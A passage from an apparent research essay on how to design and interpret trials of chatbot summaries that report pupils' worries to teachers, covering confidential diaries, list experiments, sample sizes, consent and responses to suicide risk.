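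The first answer gives *d*, the second gives *s*, and the rest show where the other matters went. To estimate *r*, people who don't know which arm a pupil is in can check by hand whether a sample of her typed worries reached the summary, as described earlier. Researchers should also ask the teacher what she thinks has been happening to the pupil and compare her answer with the diary. This directly measures what the teacher knows and what she has wrong. The four shares show whether any loss comes from the pupils or the software.

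Pupils may not remember or admit which other chatbots they used, so records from their devices would help. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) describes a study by Aura, an online safety company, that combined data on the daily device use of 3,000 teenagers with surveys of families. A trial would need to record only which AI services a pupil opened and for how long, not what she typed. But collecting these records is another kind of monitoring, so it would have to be the same in every arm, and it would still miss questions typed on a friend's phone.

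Older studies show why the other services matter. Festic and colleagues summarise research on the summer of 2013, when the public learned how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did Google searches for sensitive terms. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose. Someone who saw only Google's figures could have concluded that people had lost interest in these subjects.

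People may also hide things from the researchers. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people answer a sensitive question falsely only when four conditions hold: they have in mind someone who might judge or punish them, they believe that person could learn or guess their answer, they believe that person would prefer a different answer, and they expect bad consequences if they don't give the preferred one. A survey that the school runs on its own laptops could easily meet all four. In the Swedish study *The Role of the Family's Emotional Climate*, the research team collected the questionnaires from classrooms itself, which should make the second condition less likely.

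A *list experiment* hides each pupil's answer even from the researchers. Half the pupils, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I used a chatbot for homework this week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I used another chatbot so that my school wouldn't see what I wrote." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20% of pupils have used another chatbot to keep the school from seeing what they wrote.

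Blair and colleagues describe a survey that used this method with 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. When asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money from a party or politician as the list implied. But the list implied that considerably more people had voted for someone because of the money than admitted it. A pupil might likewise admit that she uses two chatbots but not that she chose the second one to avoid her teacher's monitoring.

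The privacy of a list experiment makes its estimates much less precise. With 2,000 people, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically misses by chance, is 1.10 percentage points for a direct question and 4.09 for a list, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list gives the more accurate estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 with 2,000. When researchers expected people to underreport something, the average shortfall was only 3.5 points. Asking every pupil about two different lists, with the fifth statement in only one of them, roughly halves the variance, but it is still several times that of a direct question.

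So a direct, confidential question will usually be better than a list experiment. Self-harm may be an exception, since much of this research concerns politics, and Blair and colleagues mention an earlier review in which 30% to 70% of confirmed drug users understated their use. Underreporting cancels out in a trial if pupils in every arm do it equally, but they may not. A pupil whose chats go to her teacher has more reason to suspect that her survey does too, and if she falsely says she hides nothing, monitoring will look better than it is. A list experiment could check for this in principle, but with 2,000 people it would reliably detect only differences of more than about 20 percentage points between two groups.

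### What a quiet dashboard means

Suppose a school's summaries mention serious worries 40 times in October and 20 times in March. The head teacher would like to believe that pupils are happier. They could also be hiding more, or the supplier could have switched to a cheaper model that leaves more out. The number of worrying summaries falls in all these cases, so the school has to look at something else:

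| What to check | Pupils have fewer worries | Pupils withhold them | Pupils use another app | The software omits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries in confidential diaries | Fewer | As many | As many | As many |
| Worries in the monitored transcripts | Fewer | Fewer, or vaguer | Fewer | As many |
| Use of other AI services | No change | No change | More | No change |
| Test worries that reach the summary | As many | As many | As many | Fewer |

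The diaries help distinguish safety from hiding because they count worries without relying on the monitored chat. If the share of pupils with a serious worry stays at 15% while the number of worrying summaries halves, the school is missing pupils it would previously have noticed. The other rows help to show how this happens. For the last row, testers type scripted worries into their own accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT. Several causes can operate at once, and a pupil who has stopped asking anyone will look like one who withholds worries unless pupils are also asked in the diary whether they have stopped.

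Hospitals face the same problem when they count harm to patients. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes how the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined the care of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG found that 299 had been harmed, then asked the hospitals about 266 of the harmful events. The hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of those events, so a hospital with few reports might have been safe or just bad at recording harm.

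HHS OIG could tell the difference only because it had identified the events through a separate medical review. In many of the missed cases, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff didn't consider the event to be harm or said they didn't normally record that kind. A school whose software defines "distress" narrowly could miss half its unhappy pupils in the same way, even if none of them were hiding it.

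### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial picks one matter at random from each pupil's diary and checks whether the teacher knows about it. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares she knows about in two arms, the number of pupils needed in each arm is about

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The factor of 7.85 in the formula gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives 118 pupils per arm for the model's first case, where knowledge rises from 30% to 47.5%, and about 1,970 per arm for the second, where it falls from 30% to 26%.

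Pupils in the same class resemble one another, so 30 classmates provide less information than 30 unrelated pupils. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates are. With 30 pupils per class and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The first case then needs ten classes per arm and the second about 160.

A trial with ten classes per arm would probably detect the benefit if pupils kept using the chatbot. If they took their worries elsewhere, the trial would probably find no significant difference, and a school could wrongly conclude that summaries do no harm. The trial would have a better chance of detecting that pupils tell teachers less, because a fall in *d* from 30% to 20% can be detected with only about 290 pupils per arm, before correcting for the grouping of pupils into classes.

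Trials of that size are possible but expensive. *A hybrid digital parenting programme to prevent abuse of adolescents in Tanzania* is the plan for a trial of a parenting app with 2,400 caregiver-adolescent pairs in 80 groups. Under the assumptions above, a two-arm monitoring trial with the same numbers of pairs and groups could detect a fall in knowledge of about eight points, but probably not a fall of four. A company such as Meta could include enough families more easily by introducing a new report to randomly chosen families first, though it would need outside help to find out what teenagers do in other companies' apps.

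### Consent, and what to do about danger

In the Swedish study, researchers sent letters to pupils and parents in 32 languages and included every pupil whose parents didn't object. That may be enough for a questionnaire, but a trial that collects private chats should also ask the pupil, especially if the parent who gives permission is also the observer. As with monitoring, those with the most to hide will probably refuse, so the results will apply best to people who don't much mind being monitored. Researchers should at least ask for consent before assigning pupils to arms at random, so that pupils can't join only if they get the arm they like, and report how many refused.

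The diaries need protection from the observer and the courts. *A Previsit Mobile Health App (Health-E You/Salud iTu) for Male Adolescents* describes a planned American trial on sexual health that has a certificate of confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which protects its data from subpoena.

But researchers can't promise complete secrecy if a child writes that she plans to kill herself tonight. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues asked a panel of experts, including people with experience of suicidal thoughts, what studies of people at risk should do. The experts agreed that someone should check the data at least every weekday and respond to signs of imminent danger within 24 hours. They preferred that a person respond, rather than an automated message, when the risk is high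 or the participant is a minor, and thought researchers should contact a parent if an adolescent at high risk doesn't answer. They split evenly on whether to call the emergency services.

Studies do this very differently. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, researchers in China contacted participants within 15 minutes of a worrying answer and called their parents if they hadn't replied after another 15. *SIMON*, a four-week diary study, was designed without real-time responses, partly because experts don't agree on how to judge someone's risk and partly because answers arrive only when the phone has Wi-Fi. Participants were given helpline details instead. Relying on helplines alone would be hard to justify in a trial with children.

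Acting on danger also affects what the trial can measure. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants every time they report hurting themselves may discourage them from reporting it. If the researchers call a girl's mother about something in her diary, the diary becomes another monitored channel, and the girl may start leaving things out of it too. These calls would also act as a kind of alert, even in the arm without reports.

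Researchers can limit the damage by applying the same narrow safety rule in every arm, explaining it to pupils beforehand, and counting what a teacher or parent learned from a safety call separately from what the summaries revealed. The trial would then measure what reports add for families who already have an emergency alert. List experiments can't be part of the safety rule, since nobody can tell which pupil's answer included the dangerous statement. They are better suited to studying whether pupils have switched apps than whether pupils are suicidal.
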